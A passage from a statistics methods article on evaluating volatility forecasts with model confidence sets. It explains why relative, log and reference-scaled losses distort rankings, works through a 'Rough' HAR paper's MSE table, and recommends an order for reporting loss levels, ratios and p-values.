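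Averaging the losses within windows before dividing helps. If the reference's errors are independent and normal, the reciprocal of its MSE over n periods has a finite moment of order p only if p is below n/2. The condition for the bootstrap therefore requires at least five periods per window for MSE, and a similar argument gives at least three for MAE. Ratios from such short windows would still be very erratic.

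#### Log losses

Taking logs of the window losses removes the reference, because

log(L_i/L_R) − log(L_j/L_R) = log L_i − log L_j

Applying the MCS to log relative losses gives the same result for every reference, and tiny denominators distort the average much less. But the null hypothesis becomes equal expected log loss, so the best models are those with the lowest geometric mean loss. Suppose model A has a loss of 1 in every window, while model B has a loss of 0.5 in half of the windows and 1.6 in the other half. B's mean loss is 1.05, so A is better by the usual definition. B's geometric mean loss is √0.8, or about 0.89, so an MCS on log losses would drop A given enough windows. A user who cares about total loss would want to keep A.

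Each window also counts as one observation, so 847 days split into monthly windows give about 40 observations, a small sample for an MCS. Taking logs of single-day losses would keep all 847, but it gives enormous credit for near-perfect forecasts, and the log of a zero loss is minus infinity.

### Scaling by a quantity known beforehand

Dividing by the reference's loss also changes which forecast is best. Gneiting proved a general result about losses multiplied by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y. For squared error, the forecast with the lowest expected weighted loss is

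E[Y·w(Y)] / E[w(Y)]

instead of the mean E[Y]. One case is the squared percentage error, for which the weight is 1/y². If the outcome is 1 or 2 with equal probability, the mean is 1.5, but the best forecast under this loss is 0.75/0.625, or 1.2. Low outcomes have more weight, so low forecasts do better.

When the denominator is the reference's squared error, the weight is 1/(y − r)², where r is the reference's forecast. Outcomes close to r get the most weight, which favors forecasts close to r. For example, if the reference forecasts 20 and the outcome is 21 or 30 with equal probability, the weights are 1 and 1/100 respectively.

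| Forecast | MSE | Average squared error relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (the reference) | 50.5 | 1.00 |
| 21.09 (best by the formula) | 39.7 | 0.40 |
| 25.5 (the true mean) | 20.25 | 10.23 |

The true mean has the lowest MSE, but its relative loss is about ten times the reference's. The forecast with the lowest relative loss is close to the reference's forecast, and its MSE is almost twice that of the true mean.

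Gneiting's theorem requires the weight to have a finite expected value. If the outcome is continuous and can fall arbitrarily close to the reference forecast r, the expected value of 1/(y − r)² is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. Every forecast other than r then has an infinite expected ratio, while r has a ratio of exactly 1, so no model can beat the reference on this measure, even one that uses the true distribution. Dividing by a window's MSE weakens this effect because the denominator depends less on any single outcome, but the effect remains in short windows.

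A scale that is known when the forecast is made avoids this problem, because it is constant on any given date and multiplying a loss by a positive constant leaves the best forecast unchanged. Suitable scales include the variance of the series in the training data and the past error of a naive forecast, as in MASE. An MCS on these scaled losses still targets the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error.

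As with pooled sets, the scale still affects which imperfect model ranks higher. If the researcher updates the scale over time, calm periods usually get more weight than turbulent ones. For volatility forecasts, QLIKE avoids the choice of scale because its loss differences are unit-free, so researchers can average them across assets directly.

### Reading the "Rough" HAR table

*The "Rough" HAR Model* reports its results in a way worth copying. In its MSE table, each fund's entries are ratios of averages, and the note below the table explains the ratios and the stars. An appendix lists the exact p-values and the settings (T_max, blocks of 20 days and 5,000 resamples).

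For XLE, the energy fund, the ratios and the stars again rank the models differently. A HAR model in logarithms has a day-ahead MSE 45% below that of ordinary HAR, yet HAR has three stars, with a p-value of 0.27. The log-AR model, which regresses only on the previous day's log volatility, has an MSE 31% below HAR's but only two stars. Its excess loss over the best models is smaller than HAR's but evidently easier to distinguish from noise.

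Under MSE, the 90% set contains every model for every fund and horizon. The paper attributes this to low power, and using T_max, which is more conservative than T_R, may contribute. Under QLIKE, the same procedure excludes the HAR-type models for most funds at the daily and weekly horizons. Readers could wrongly conclude that the differences are well established if they saw only the MSE ratios, or that there are none if they saw only the MSE stars.

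The bottom row of average ratios has no stars because no single test corresponds to it. A single fund can also distort a plain average. At the monthly horizon, log-RAR, one of the paper's "rough" models, has a lower MSE than HAR on six of the ten funds, yet its average ratio is above 1 because its ratio for XLU, the utilities fund, is 1.233.

| Summary of log-RAR's ten monthly MSE ratios | All ten funds | Without XLU |
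|---|---|---|
| Average of ratios | 1.019 | 0.995 |
| Geometric mean ratio | 1.016 | 0.994 |
| Median ratio | 0.992 | 0.986 |

The geometric mean is almost the same as the plain average. Most of the ratios are close to 1, so the asymmetry of the ratio scale has little effect, and a single bad fund raises both averages. By the median, log-RAR is slightly better than HAR on a typical fund. Log-RAR's MCS p-value on XLU is 0.56, so even its 23% excess loss there could easily be noise. The ratio of average losses over all ten funds would be a useful fourth summary, but readers can't calculate it because the table doesn't report loss levels.

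A pooled MCS could determine which entries in the bottom row get stars. If the researcher first divided each fund's daily losses by HAR's MSE on that fund over the whole evaluation period, each model's pooled mean would equal its entry in the bottom row. But these weights depend on HAR's losses in the evaluation period, so they would be known only after that period and would change with the reference model. Scaling by each fund's variance in the training data avoids both problems, but the MCS would then test a different average from the one in the bottom row.

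### An order for reporting results

A table of relative losses is easiest to interpret if the paper gives the results in this order:

1. **Loss levels.** Print the reference's average loss for each series, with its units and the number of periods. Readers can then recover every other model's loss from its ratio, change the reference, and add up losses where that makes sense.
2. **The ratio of averages for each series.** Divide the model's average loss over the whole evaluation period by the reference's. Do not average daily or monthly ratios within a series.
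3. **MCS p-values for each series.** Calculate them from the losses, not from period-by-period ratios, and state the test statistic, block length and number of resamples. Stars can stand in the main table if the p-values are in an appendix.
4. **One average across series, identified by name.** Use the ratio of averages if the losses have the same units and an error costs the same on every series. Otherwise use the geometric mean, and say how it weights the series and treats zeros. Choose it before seeing the results, and add the number of series on which the model beats the reference.

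Only a pooled MCS run on the same average can justify stars in the last row. If a journal or an earlier study requires the plain average of ratios, the paper should also report the average of the inverted ratios, with the model as the reference, because both averages can exceed 1.

For log-RAR at the monthly horizon, the fourth item could read, "The equally weighted geometric mean of the ten MSE ratios to HAR is 1.016. The ratio is below 1 on six of the ten funds and is largest for XLU, at 1.233."
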